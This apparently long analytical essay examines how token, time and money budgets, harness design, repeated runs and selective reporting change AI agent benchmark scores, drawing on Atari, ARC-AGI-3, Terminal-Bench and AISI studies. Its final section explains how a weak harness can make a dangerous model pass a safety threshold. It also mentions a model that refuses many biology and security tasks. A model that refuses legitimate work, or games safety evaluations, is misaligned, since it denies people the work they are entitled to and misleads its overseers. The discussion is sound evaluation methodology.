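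Suppose two imaginary agents have these average scores at different token limits.

| Tokens per task | 1 million | 2 million | 4 million | 8 million | 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 30 | 42 | 50 | 54 | 55 |
| Agent B | 10 | 24 | 44 | 62 | 74 |

Agent A scores 6 points higher than agent B when a benchmark stops both at 4 million tokens, but 19 points lower when the limit is 16 million.

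Suppose a million tokens from A cost $10, take half an hour and cover 100 moves, while a million tokens from B cost $2.50, take two hours and cover 25 moves. The next table applies four limits to the same two curves.

| Limit per task | Tokens A can use | A's score | Tokens B can use | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million tokens | 4 million | 50 | 4 million | 44 |
| 4 hours | 8 million | 54 | 2 million | 24 |
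| $20 | 2 million | 42 | 8 million | 62 |
| 200 moves | 2 million | 42 | 8 million | 62 |

A wins under the limits on tokens and time, and B wins under the limits on money and actions. An evaluator who publishes the whole curve doesn't have to choose a cutoff, but still has to choose a unit. The two curves cross when plotted against tokens, but B is ahead everywhere from $10 to $40 when they are plotted against dollars.

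The PokéAgent Challenge shows the same effect with real models. It ranks agents by how much of the route they complete, then by time, and uses the number of actions only to break ties. Gemini 3 Flash, the fastest of the five models that Karten and colleagues tested, took more actions than Gemini 3 Pro, so a ranking by actions would put Pro above Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost three to four times as much as the Gemini models, and a tight spending limit could have stopped it before the end.

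In the challenge's other track, agents fight Pokémon battles against each other. The usual limit of 60 to 90 seconds per turn proved too short for language models, so the organisers added a version with almost unlimited time. They also kept the faster rules so that programs trained specially for battling could play many games. A language model that loses under the faster rules may have run out of time before choosing a move, so the loss is not reliable evidence that it chooses moves badly.

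### Atari's two budgets

Reinforcement-learning researchers had already seen a change of budget alter the result of a comparison. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019), by Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues, allowed only 100,000 steps per game. At four frames per step, that is 400,000 frames, or about two hours of play, which is one five-hundredth of the usual 200 million frames.

SimPLe learned to predict what the game would show next and then practised on those predictions. With little real play, it did better on most games than Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. This looked like good evidence that an agent learns faster if it builds a model of the game.

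But Rainbow's standard settings suited long training. The agent played 80,000 frames, a fifth of the new budget, before it began to learn. Kaiser and colleagues tried to tune Rainbow for shorter training, but others soon found much better settings. Hado van Hasselt and colleagues retuned it for 100,000 steps in *When to Use Parametric Models in Reinforcement Learning?* (2019) and beat SimPLe on most of the games. Kacper Kielak (2020) matched or beat SimPLe mainly by letting Rainbow update its network more often, and needed far less computation.

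The small budget was a reasonable test of learning from little experience, but the first comparison partly measured how well each method's settings suited that budget. Similarly, a harness tuned on runs of 50 steps may summarise too early or give up too soon in a run of 5,000.

The frame limit also didn't count computation. SimPLe could train in games simulated by its own model, and Rainbow could update its network any number of times, without using more frames. In ARC-AGI-3, RHAE likewise doesn't count the computation used for planning.

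### What larger token limits reveal

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured what happens when agents get many more tokens than usual. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic in one simple harness on five benchmarks, with limits of 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt. The harness summarised the history whenever it passed 130,000 tokens, and each model tried each task ten times.

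They read the score at every smaller budget from the same long runs. If run i earns a final score sᵢ, and first reaches that score after κᵢ tokens, then its score at a budget of t tokens is

Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise.

Averaging Sᵢ(t) over the runs gives the curve. This takes far fewer runs than testing each budget separately, but it assumes the agent would have behaved the same way under a smaller limit. An agent told it had only a million tokens might have skipped some checks and answered sooner.

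The table shows the average gain in score, in points, when going from the limits that published evaluations typically use to AISI's limits. Where the typical limits vary, the gain is measured from the highest one.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Usual token limit | AISI's limit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line work | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
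| FrontierMath | Hard mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains there and on Humanity's Last Exam varied a lot between models. On HealthBench, by contrast, multiplying the tiny usual limit by more than 600 made almost no difference, so a small budget can be enough.

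AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 summary, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks. This seems to contradict the figures for software, but the results differ because they start from different token limits. An evaluator who allows about 1 million tokens on Terminal-Bench will miss most of the available gain, while one who allows 7.3 million will miss very little. Both limits fall within normal practice.

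Some of the improvement comes from extra guesses. The agents could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any of them was right, even when the agent didn't know which one. Scoring only the first or last answer lowered the results on most benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points when the harness reported whether each answer was correct and 9.3 when it didn't. Such feedback is realistic for a programmer who can run tests but not for someone asking an expert question that nobody has answered before, so a curve that includes it overstates what that person would get for their money.

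### Longer tasks and newer models

Token limits are a particular problem for long-horizon comparisons because a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and a test of long-horizon ability needs those tasks most. The longer a task takes a skilled person, the more tokens an agent needs to finish it. AISI measured this relationship on 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, using the successful run with the fewest tokens for each. Tokens grew roughly as human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so doubling the length of a task multiplies the tokens by between 1.6 and 2.

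About 8% of AISI's cyber tasks had no successful run below 10 million tokens, and some needed up to 50 million. In a larger exercise called The Last Ones, the agent has to break into a simulated network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

AISI also recalculated the models' time horizons as the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, instead of METR's 50%. For the leading models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours at 50 million. AISI notes elsewhere that the longest task in the suite takes a person 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation. There is good evidence that the estimate rises with more tokens, but not for the exact number of hours.

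Newer models gained the most from larger limits. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while later ones mostly kept improving. A low limit therefore understates newer models' abilities more than older models', which makes progress look slower than it is. Among models released over the previous year, AISI's trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at a limit of 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Newer models still did worse than their predecessors on between 10% and 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

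Large limits need not be very expensive for tasks of this kind. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. That is modest for a government institute or a large laboratory, but could be too much for a university group testing ten models in three harnesses.

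A low limit can also keep an old benchmark useful for ranking models once they can solve most of its tasks. AISI found that without the cap of 2.5 million tokens, the best models succeeded so often that it couldn't calculate their time horizons. But a ranking made under a low limit reflects how efficiently the models work, so presenting it as a measure of the hardest task each model can do will mislead readers.

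### The computer the agent works on

A coding agent also needs computing resources to install software and run programs. Anthropic tested how much these resources affect scores by running Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six different allocations. According to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), the score was 6 percentage points higher with the most generous allocation than with the least. This difference is larger than the usual gap between the top models on a leaderboard.

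Raising resources up to about three times the benchmark's specification mainly prevented spurious failures, such as a program crashing because of a brief peak in memory use. Raising them further let agents solve problems they had previously failed. For example, one agent might install a large statistics package to analyse some data, while another writes the few formulas it needs. The first runs out of memory on a small machine, but on a large one both succeed and the first may finish sooner, so the choice of machine also determines which approach the benchmark rewards.

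gu-log's *Anthropic Exposes AI Benchmarks' Dirty Secret* (2026) reports that Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points. The advice matters most when different teams ran the models on different machines. Identical machines remove that problem, but a small machine can still penalise one model's approach more than another's.

According to Terminal-Bench (2026), eight tasks in version 2.0 had too few resources for at least one valid solution to finish consistently. Other tasks had outdated software or instructions that didn't match the tests. Version 2.1 repaired 28 of the 89 tasks, and *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports that scores rose by up to 12 points across 19 agents. The order of the agents barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 means an identical order. Scores can therefore be far off while the ranking is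 nearly correct. Most of the repairs had nothing to do with memory or time, however, so this doesn't prove that resource limits leave rankings intact.

For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's maintainers borrowed Anthropic's approach. They first ran the tasks with far more resources than the tasks needed, then chose limits high enough not to affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely reach. This works well when the aim is to find out what an agent can do and the evaluator can afford the longest runs.

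Large differences in consumption remain, however. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and Sonnet 5 still sometimes ran out of time or exceeded the reply length limit. Its run would have been cheaper only if its tokens cost, on average, less than about 30% as much as Opus 5's. A buyer can't see this in a table that shows only the percentage of tasks solved.

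### Better harnesses or more attempts?

If a new harness raises a model's score, part of the gain may come from extra computation. The harness might try a task several times, check each answer with another model call, or let the agent work for longer. A simpler harness might do just as well with the same budget.

This is especially likely with harness evolution, in which a program repeatedly tests a harness, studies the failures and rewrites it. Every round of testing is another attempt at the tasks. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared harness evolution with simpler ways to use five rounds of attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, using Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. In one condition, the methods could use the benchmark's tests to see which attempts had succeeded. In the other, the model had to judge its own work. The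 scores are averages over the three models.

| Method | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt in the starting harness | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Five separate attempts, then choose one | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Five attempts, each building on the last | 69.3 | 76.9 |
| Harness rewritten for the whole benchmark | 67.4 | 69.7 |
| Harness rewritten for each task | 71.8 | 75.5 |

Trying five times and choosing the best attempt beat both kinds of harness rewriting, with and without the tests. Rewriting the harness for the whole benchmark without tests lowered the average score, mostly because GPT-5.4's score fell from 75.3 to 69.7.

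The 12-point gap in the last column between separate attempts and the rewritten harness exaggerates the difference. The 82.0 for separate attempts counts a task as solved if any of the five attempts passed, whereas the 69.7 for the rewritten harness is based on a single attempt. Harness evolution scored 79.0 when success in any of five attempts counted, which reduces the gap to 3 points.

Wang and colleagues report that the benefit of evolved harnesses carried over to new tasks only to a limited extent. This weakens the argument that harness evolution is a better use of money than repeated attempts because developers pay for the search once, but for five attempts on every task. Even on the tasks used for the search, the single-attempt score improved by just 2.1 points. GPT-5.4 mini's score in the unchanged starting harness differed by 2.5 points between the two halves of the experiment, so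 the improvement could easily be chance.

For long games, however, Wang and colleagues found that rewriting a well-engineered harness for a particular game beat repeated attempts in a fixed harness by 80% on ARC-AGI-3 and by 11% on a set of games called EdgeBench, with matched budgets. They suggest that games suit this method because games leave room for improvement, require the agent to adapt to unfamiliar rules and give detailed feedback. Rewriting the harness to record the right information can prevent a misunderstanding that another attempt at an unfamiliar game may repeat.

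Extra computation also can't explain the gains from reasoning replay and compaction on ARC-AGI-3, because OpenAI's models used fewer tokens with those features. In VISTA, higher limits on actions and time accounted for only a small part of the improvement.

So the explanation differs between cases, and an evaluator can tell which one applies only by giving the old harness the same budget as the new one. That budget should include the attempts used to develop the new harness. Human engineers also run a benchmark many times while they improve their code, but published costs usually leave out those earlier runs.

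### The $10,000 limit

ARC Prize limits both moves and spending. According to The Decoder, it planned to cap moves at five times the human number to limit costs. An agent that slow would score very little on the current level anyway, but if the cutoff comes just before it discovers a rule, it also loses the chance to use that rule on later levels.

ARC Prize's $10,000 limit is harder to reconcile with practice, since the GPT-6 Astra runs cost roughly $17,000 to $50,000 each. The testing policy still stated the limit without exceptions in late November 2026, and the September version of the leaderboard page says it shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. The policy links to the announcement of Astra's results, but neither document gives a reason for exceeding the limit.

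ARC Prize had handled an earlier case more clearly. In December 2024, it tested OpenAI's o3 on the first ARC-AGI benchmark with two amounts of computation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) lists 75.7% for the smaller run, which made 6 attempts per puzzle and cost $2,680. The larger run made 1,024 attempts per puzzle and used 172 times as much computation, which would cost about $460,000 at the same rate. Chollet, in a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2024), gave 75.7% as the score within the $10,000 limit and reported the larger run's 87.5% separately, so readers could see how o3 scored both within the limit and above it.

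Enforcing the $10,000 limit on Astra would almost certainly have made its scores much lower. ARC Prize marks unfinished tasks as incorrect, so a run stopped at the limit would have scored zero on the remaining games. If each run had spent its money evenly across the 55 games, the Standard score at maximum effort would have been about 24% instead of 62.7%, and the Provider Adapter score about 57% instead of 98.6%. The real figures would depend on the order of the games and on how long the agent got stuck in each.

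Limiting each run to a fixed sum of money would most disadvantage an agent that plays badly. Astra's Standard run at medium effort cost nearly twice as much as the run at maximum effort and scored 24 points lower. Under such a limit, the agent at medium effort would have attempted fewer games and done worse in them.

Whether a run meets a dollar limit also depends on the provider's prices, because ARC Prize calculates costs from public rates. If OpenAI had charged 43% less, the cheapest Astra run would have met the limit with the same moves.

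## How runs are selected, repeated and reported

A comparison of two agents can mislead even when they share a harness and a budget, because an agent's score usually varies between runs and the people reporting the results choose which scores to publish.

Much of the variation comes from the model, which picks each token partly at random. One different token early in a long run can lead to a different plan and a different result. Reinforcement-learning programs also use random numbers, both to set a network's starting weights and to choose exploratory moves. A single number, the seed, fixes the sequence of random numbers, so retraining the same algorithm with a new seed shows how much its score depends on chance.

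### One algorithm that looked like two

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves were so far apart that a standard test indicated they came from different distributions (p = 0.0016). If the curves had been labelled as two different algorithms, readers would probably have concluded that one was better.

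There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and the most uneven division will often show a large difference. The experiment therefore shows that chance can produce such a difference, but not how often it does. The risk was still real because researchers ran so few trials. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reports that every paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer. Henderson and colleagues also criticised publishing only the best few of several runs. Running several seeds is now textbook advice, as in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

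### Interquartile means and bootstrap intervals

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) measured how unreliable scores from a few runs can be. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on all 26 games of the 100,000-step Atari benchmark, where most published results came from three or five runs. They then drew small sets from their 100 runs to see how much a paper's reported score could vary by chance. The published median scores were often well above or below what many runs would give. DER (from van Hasselt's group) and OTR (from Kielak), both retuned versions of Rainbow, may even belong in the opposite order from the published one.

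Comparing medians dependably took 50 to 100 runs, and few projects could do that many. Agarwal and colleagues therefore proposed the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of all the scores and averages the rest. For example, the mean of the eight scores 0, 0, 10, 20, 30, 60, 80 and 1,000 is 150, almost entirely because of the one game with a score of 1,000. The median is 25 and would stay at 25 if the 60 became 600 or the 10 became 0. The interquartile mean is the average of 10, 20, 30 and 60, which is 30. It is less sensitive to outliers than the mean and uses more of the data than the median, so it needs fewer runs than the median to detect the same improvement.

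They also recommended publishing an interval with every average, calculated with the stratified bootstrap. If an evaluator has five runs of each of 26 games, a program draws five scores at random from each game's five, allowing repeats, and calculates the interquartile mean of all 130 draws. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Drawing separately within each game ("stratified") keeps every game equally represented. In their tests, the intervals were about right with ten runs per game and too narrow with three. The intervals reflect only random variation between runs, because the games stay the same in every draw.

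The bootstrap works for language-model agents with little change, but the interquartile mean often doesn't. If an agent passes 20% of its attempts at pass-or-fail tasks, its interquartile mean is zero, because the calculation discards the top quarter of scores, which contains every pass. The interquartile mean works better for graded scores such as RHAE, but it would still hide the games in which an agent makes no progress.

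### What one run can tell

Two of the nine Holistic Agent Leaderboard benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues reanalysed have exactly 50 tasks. Suppose an agent would succeed on 50% of an endless supply of similar tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of its score on n tasks, where p is the success rate:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.07

If an agent has a 50% chance of solving each task, its score on a single run of 50 tasks has a standard error of about 7 points, and about 95% of such runs would score between 36% and 64%. Halving the standard error takes 200 tasks. If two such agents each attempt their own 50 tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 10 points.

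The formula assumes that the tasks are independent. When Miller accounted for related groups of questions, the error was up to three times as large. The levels of one ARC-AGI-3 game are related in this way, so the error depends more on the number of games than on the number of levels. Published errors may often be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation software understates errors by 40% to 60%.

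An evaluator can often reduce the uncertainty without extra runs by giving both agents the same tasks and comparing their results task by task. Suppose agent A solves 28 of 50 tasks and agent B solves 23, a gap of 10 points. If both solve the same 22 tasks, A alone solves 6 and B alone solves 1, they disagree on only 7 tasks. The standard error of the gap is then about 5 points, half of what the two totals alone would suggest, because most of the uncertainty in each score came from whether the test happened to include easy tasks, which affected both agents equally. But if, with the same totals, A alone solves 20 tasks and B alone solves 15, the standard error is about 12 points and comparing task by task doesn't help. The method requires results for each task, so it can't be used when a report gives only averages.

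Task-level results can also show when a lead depends heavily on one task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a configuration that led another by 0.054 on a group of tasks and by 0.300 on one of them. Nobody had repeated the run, so there was no way to tell whether the larger lead would recur.

Repeated runs show whether an agent succeeds reliably, which extra tasks can't. For example, two agents could both average 50% on the same 50 tasks. One might always solve the same 25 and never the others, while the other has an even chance of solving each task on every run.

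| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Typical variation between runs of the same tasks | 0 points | 7 points |
| Standard error for similar tasks, one run | 7 points | 7 points |
| Standard error for similar tasks, ten runs | 7 points | 2 points |
| Tasks solved at least once in five attempts | 50% | 97% |
| Tasks solved in all five attempts | 50% | 3% |

Suppose one agent solves the same half of the tasks on every run, while another has a 50% chance of solving each task. A single run can't tell them apart, even with 5,000 tasks, because both would score about 50%. Five runs of the same tasks would easily show the difference. But even ten runs don't reduce the error in the first agent's score, because that error comes entirely from which tasks are in the test.

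Real agents fall between the two. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open models in two harnesses on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times for each setup. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the setup. One model, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt in the harness its developers had used to train it. With five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. The 52.9% figure is relevant to a user who can check the answer and retry, and the 15.5% figure to one who needs the agent to work unattended.

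Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. When it was set to zero, the scores still varied about as much, and DeepSWE-preview's average in the other harness fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. Both harnesses kept the whole conversation, so the study didn't measure the further variation that compaction could add on longer tasks.

If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, which is typical of their results, an evaluator needs about 9 runs of each agent for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2 points, and about 36 for a gain of 1 point. Comparing programs that rewrite harnesses takes more runs, because each rewrite may produce a different harness. The median improvement in nine papers on such programs was 3.4 points. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) calculates that confirming a gap of that size on Terminal-Bench 2.1 takes 23 independent runs of each method.

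### Which runs count

Reporting the best run instead of the average can make ordinary variation look like improvement. The erratic agent's best score in five runs would average about 58%, 8 points above its true rate. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, Claude Opus and Qwen both reached 0.80 in their best attempt at an expense claim, but Qwen could not repeat its result.

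The choice of which score to report reversed a published comparison of two algorithms, CURL and DER, on Atari games. Researchers usually reported an agent's score at the end of training, but CURL's developers reported a maximum over several scores, and CURL appeared to beat DER. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's protocol, its results were far above those published for CURL, and DER was the better algorithm when both were scored the same way.

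The effect was smaller in a more recent example. The 99.9% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement matches the highest of ARC Prize's six Provider Adapter runs, each at a different effort setting. The runs averaged 98.3%, so choosing the highest added less than 2 points.

Restarting failed runs is harder to judge. If a provider's server goes down, rerunning the task is reasonable because the failure doesn't reflect the agent's ability. But a timeout can be the agent's fault, since an agent going in circles is more likely to hit a time limit than one doing well. Suppose an agent fails 40 of 100 tasks, 10 of them by running out of time, and the evaluator reruns those 10. If 4 now succeed, the score rises from 60% to 64%, while a rival whose failures were all wrong answers gets no reruns. ARC Prize faces a similar problem because timeouts are more common at high reasoning levels. When it can't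 finish testing at a level, it leaves out the score and explains why.

Even without restarts, evaluators have to decide what to count as a failure. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a score of 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Fable 5.1 often refuses tasks that touch on biology or computer security, so Vals AI let older Claude models take over after a refusal. Counting the tasks that needed this help as failures lowers the score for the same runs to 79.03%, which is closer to a score for Fable 5.1 alone.

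If the harness changes partway through a run, as it did in Gemini's first Pokémon run, the result doesn't apply to any single configuration. If an evaluator uses a newer version to rerun only the tasks that an older version failed, the final score combines the successes of both versions and may be higher than either could reach alone.

### "Superhuman" compared with whom?

The choice of human baseline can change a claim even when the agent's scores stay the same. The usual Atari scale set random play at 0% and a human tester's score at 100%. Rainbow's median was about 200%, and researchers described such results as superhuman.

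Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, considered the human tester a beginner and used world records for 58 games as the baseline instead. The median record was about 4,400% on the tester-based scale. With the records set to 100%, Rainbow's published scores had a median of 4.2%. When they retrained Rainbow under the stricter rules of Machado and colleagues, the median was 2.6%. Toromanoff and colleagues' improved agent, Rainbow-IQN, had a median of 3.1% with almost no limit on the length of a game, and beat the record in only 4 of the 58 games.

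They also found that some researchers had stopped games after 5 minutes of play and others after 30. In easy games where an agent never dies, the longer limit alone multiplies the score by about six. Many of the human records took hours of play to set.

The dispute returned after Agent57 beat the old baseline in all 57 games of the standard set. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) rejected the claim that this was superhuman and again proposed world records as the standard. However, a record is the best result from a great many attempts by practised specialists, whereas the agents' scores were averages, so the comparison sets a best run against a typical one. Either baseline can be informative if the claim names it. Rainbow, for example, was better than a beginner in most games, but not better than the best human.

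ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency against roughly the middle first-time player. A score of 100% therefore means that an agent was about as efficient as a typical successful newcomer, and is little guide to how it compares with a practised player.

### Tables assembled from different reports

When a company announces a model, it usually publishes a table comparing it with rival models, and the footnotes often show that the models ran under different conditions. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026), the methodology note for Gemini 3.5 Flash, is unusually clear about this. For SWE-Bench Pro, Google ran Gemini five times in an internal version of its Antigravity harness and averaged the scores, but it took rival models' scores from their developers' reports. Only the footnotes show that the Terminal-Bench 2.1 row in the same table is better controlled, because all its scores come from that benchmark's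 default harness.

A table in R&D World (2026) mixes scores from different harnesses in one row. It lists GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 as "83.4 with Codex CLI", beside scores from Anthropic's own reports. The same row lists Claude Mythos 5 at 88.0 and Fable 5 at 84.3. These two models have the same weights, but their scores differ because Fable's safety filter sometimes switches a task to Opus 4.8 partway through.

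In early September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published such tables within about a week of each other. Marie (2026) compared them in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* and found very different scores for the same models on two tests of computer use and office automation.

| Benchmark and model | Anthropic's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 68.3 |
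| AutomationBench, Claude Opus 5 | 26.9 | 50.3 |
| AutomationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6 | 46.7 |

Opus 5 leads Sol on AutomationBench in both Anthropic's and Meta's tables. But a reader who took Opus 5's score from Anthropic and Sol's from Meta would think Sol was ahead by almost 20 points. Marie suspects differences in the benchmark version, harness, tools, budget or scoring, but the announcements don't give enough detail to tell which. Google's and Anthropic's tables both list a score of 75.4 for Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0, but Google copied the figure from Anthropic, so the match doesn't confirm the score.

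Marie doesn't object to quoting published scores, which can be fairer than running a rival's model in an unfamiliar harness. But the new model often gets the latest harness and the highest effort setting, while its rivals keep their earlier scores. OpenAI's table, as reproduced by Vellum, put Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 beside Sol's 7.8%, although the harnesses differed. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *GPT-6 Astra* quotes a note on the same scorecard with an estimate of about 30% for Sol in Astra's harness. OpenAI had disclosed the problem but put the less comparable figure, 7.8%, in the table.

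Copied scores are a smaller problem for tests without a harness. Epoch AI compared developers' self-reported scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with its own runs and found close agreement for most developers. This is evidence against widespread exaggeration, but it doesn't show that agent scores are equally safe to copy, because a question-and-answer test has no tools, memory policy or long run that evaluators could set up differently.

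Mixing public and hidden tasks also makes comparisons uncertain, because it is unclear which set of ARC-AGI-3 games is harder. When ARC Prize verifies an outside submission, it treats public and semi-private scores up to 15 points apart as being in good agreement, so nobody can reliably convert one score into the other.

### What benchmark papers disclose

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) starts from two reports that gave the same model scores about ten points apart on SWE-bench Verified. The reports used different harnesses, and the official harness had changed version between them. After an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still didn't know which score to cite.

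They then audited the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four static ones, which consist of separate questions or short programs. They scored each paper on up to five fields, giving 0 for absent disclosure, 0.5 for partial and 1 for full.

| Field | Agent papers | Static papers |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, tasks used and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | 0.44 | Not applicable |
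| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Types of failure | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the agent papers fully specified its harness, mainly because none identified the exact software image in which the agents worked. An image name such as "latest" can point to different software a year later. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements, and suggest that harnesses automatically write these details to a file after each run.

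They say that the harness field, which applies only to agent papers, lowers the agent average. Their figures don't support this, since the average without that field is 0.36. The cost field is a more serious concern, because the static benchmark MBPP received full marks for reporting training cost, while SWE-bench received zero although it reported training time for one model. But without the cost field, the agent papers still average 0.47 and the static ones 0.71.

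One auditor scored every paper in a single pass, and several scores were judgement calls that a second auditor might change. Twelve well-known papers are also not a representative sample. The audit covers papers that introduced benchmarks, some of them several years old, so it can't show how well today's model announcements describe their runs.

### The price of a second run

Cost is the obvious reason for ARC Prize's single-run policy. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* puts the cost of the official ARC-AGI-3 runs at $20,700 for Opus 5 and $25,100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra cost about $358,500 in total, so running each one five times would have cost about $1.8 million.

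Whether one run is enough depends on the size of the gap between scores. Each game's score must fall between 0 and 100%, which limits the standard error of a 55-game average. The 36-point difference between GPT-6.2 Astra's two harnesses at maximum effort has a standard error of at most about 7 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Claude Fable 5.2's 11-point lead over Astra in the Standard harness has a standard error of at most about 8 points, so a single run of each may not be enough to show which model scores higher. ARC Prize publishes replays of individual games, so a game-by-game comparison could reduce this uncertainty without new runs.

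The limit includes luck in the choice of games as well as in the runs. We can't tell from ARC Prize's single scores how much comes from the runs alone, and there is little other evidence. The two identical runs of FT09 that differed by 40 points suggest a standard deviation of about 28 points for one game. If every game varied that much, independently of the others, the score for a full run would have a standard deviation of about 4 points. That is a guess from one pair of runs, but variation that large would make many small gaps on the leaderboard meaningless.

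An evaluator can learn more about this variation by repeating only some of the tasks. Training one agent on all 61 Atari games took Toromanoff and colleagues about a year of computing on one graphics processor, so they used one seed for the full set and five seeds for 14 games. They picked games where the first seed had shown a large difference between their two agents, which is a poor way to estimate typical variation. Choosing the games at random beforehand would avoid this problem. If each game cost about the same, repeating 10 of the 55 ARC-AGI-3 games would have cost about $4,700 for Astra's Standard run at maximum effort.

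The same budget can also cover either more settings or more runs of each. ARC Prize tested Astra once at each of six effort levels. Testing two levels three times each would have cost roughly as much and shown how much scores vary between runs, but it would have revealed less about the effect of effort. For agents that people will rely on repeatedly, that variation is also worth publishing. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Provider* page lists consistency separately from accuracy. On a test of airline customer service, Gemini 2.5 Pro is much more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Flash (71.8% to 59.0%) but slightly less consistent (0.74 to 0.75).

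## What safety evaluations need from a harness

Repeated runs in one harness show how much a score varies there, but not whether the model would have scored much higher in another harness, which is often what people most need to know in a safety evaluation. AI companies and governments test models for dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out a cyberattack or helping someone make a biological weapon. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine of the twelve companies with published safety policies had set capability thresholds, levels at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A company may therefore release a model partly because tests suggest that it lacks a dangerous capability.

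A harness that lowers every model's score by 20 points doesn't change their ranking, but it can make a dangerous model look harmless. Success in one harness shows that a model has an ability, while showing that it lacks the ability requires an evaluator to argue that the model would fail in every harness a misuser could realistically build. If B(M, H) is again the score of model M in harness H, the evaluator's claim is about the highest value of B(M, H) over all those harnesses, and a test in any one of them gives only a lower bound. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes a similar point about safety testing in general, that the worst behaviour testers find is typically only a lower bound on the harm a model could do and that current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability.

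### A model that scores 38% or 57%

Suppose a company promises stronger safeguards for any model that can solve at least 50% of a set of 100 hacking tasks. Its evaluators test a model in a simple harness with truncation, and the model solves 38 tasks. The 95% interval is about 28% to 48%, so the company concludes the model is below the threshold and releases it with ordinary safeguards. A month later, an outside team runs the same model on the same tasks in a harness with a searchable log and better tools, and the model solves 57.

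The company calculated its interval correctly, but the interval accounted only for chance variation in the choice of tasks and between runs. Ten more runs in the first harness would have made the company more confident in the wrong conclusion. Someone who only wanted a ranking might never have noticed the problem. For example, if a second model scored 28% in the first harness and 47% in the other, the first model would lead by 10 points in both.

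Overestimating what a misuser could do also causes harm. If no realistic misuser could get the model to score above 38%, a company that acted on the 57% score would delay a useful product or make it refuse legitimate requests. But the company can correct that mistake with more testing, whereas it can't recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

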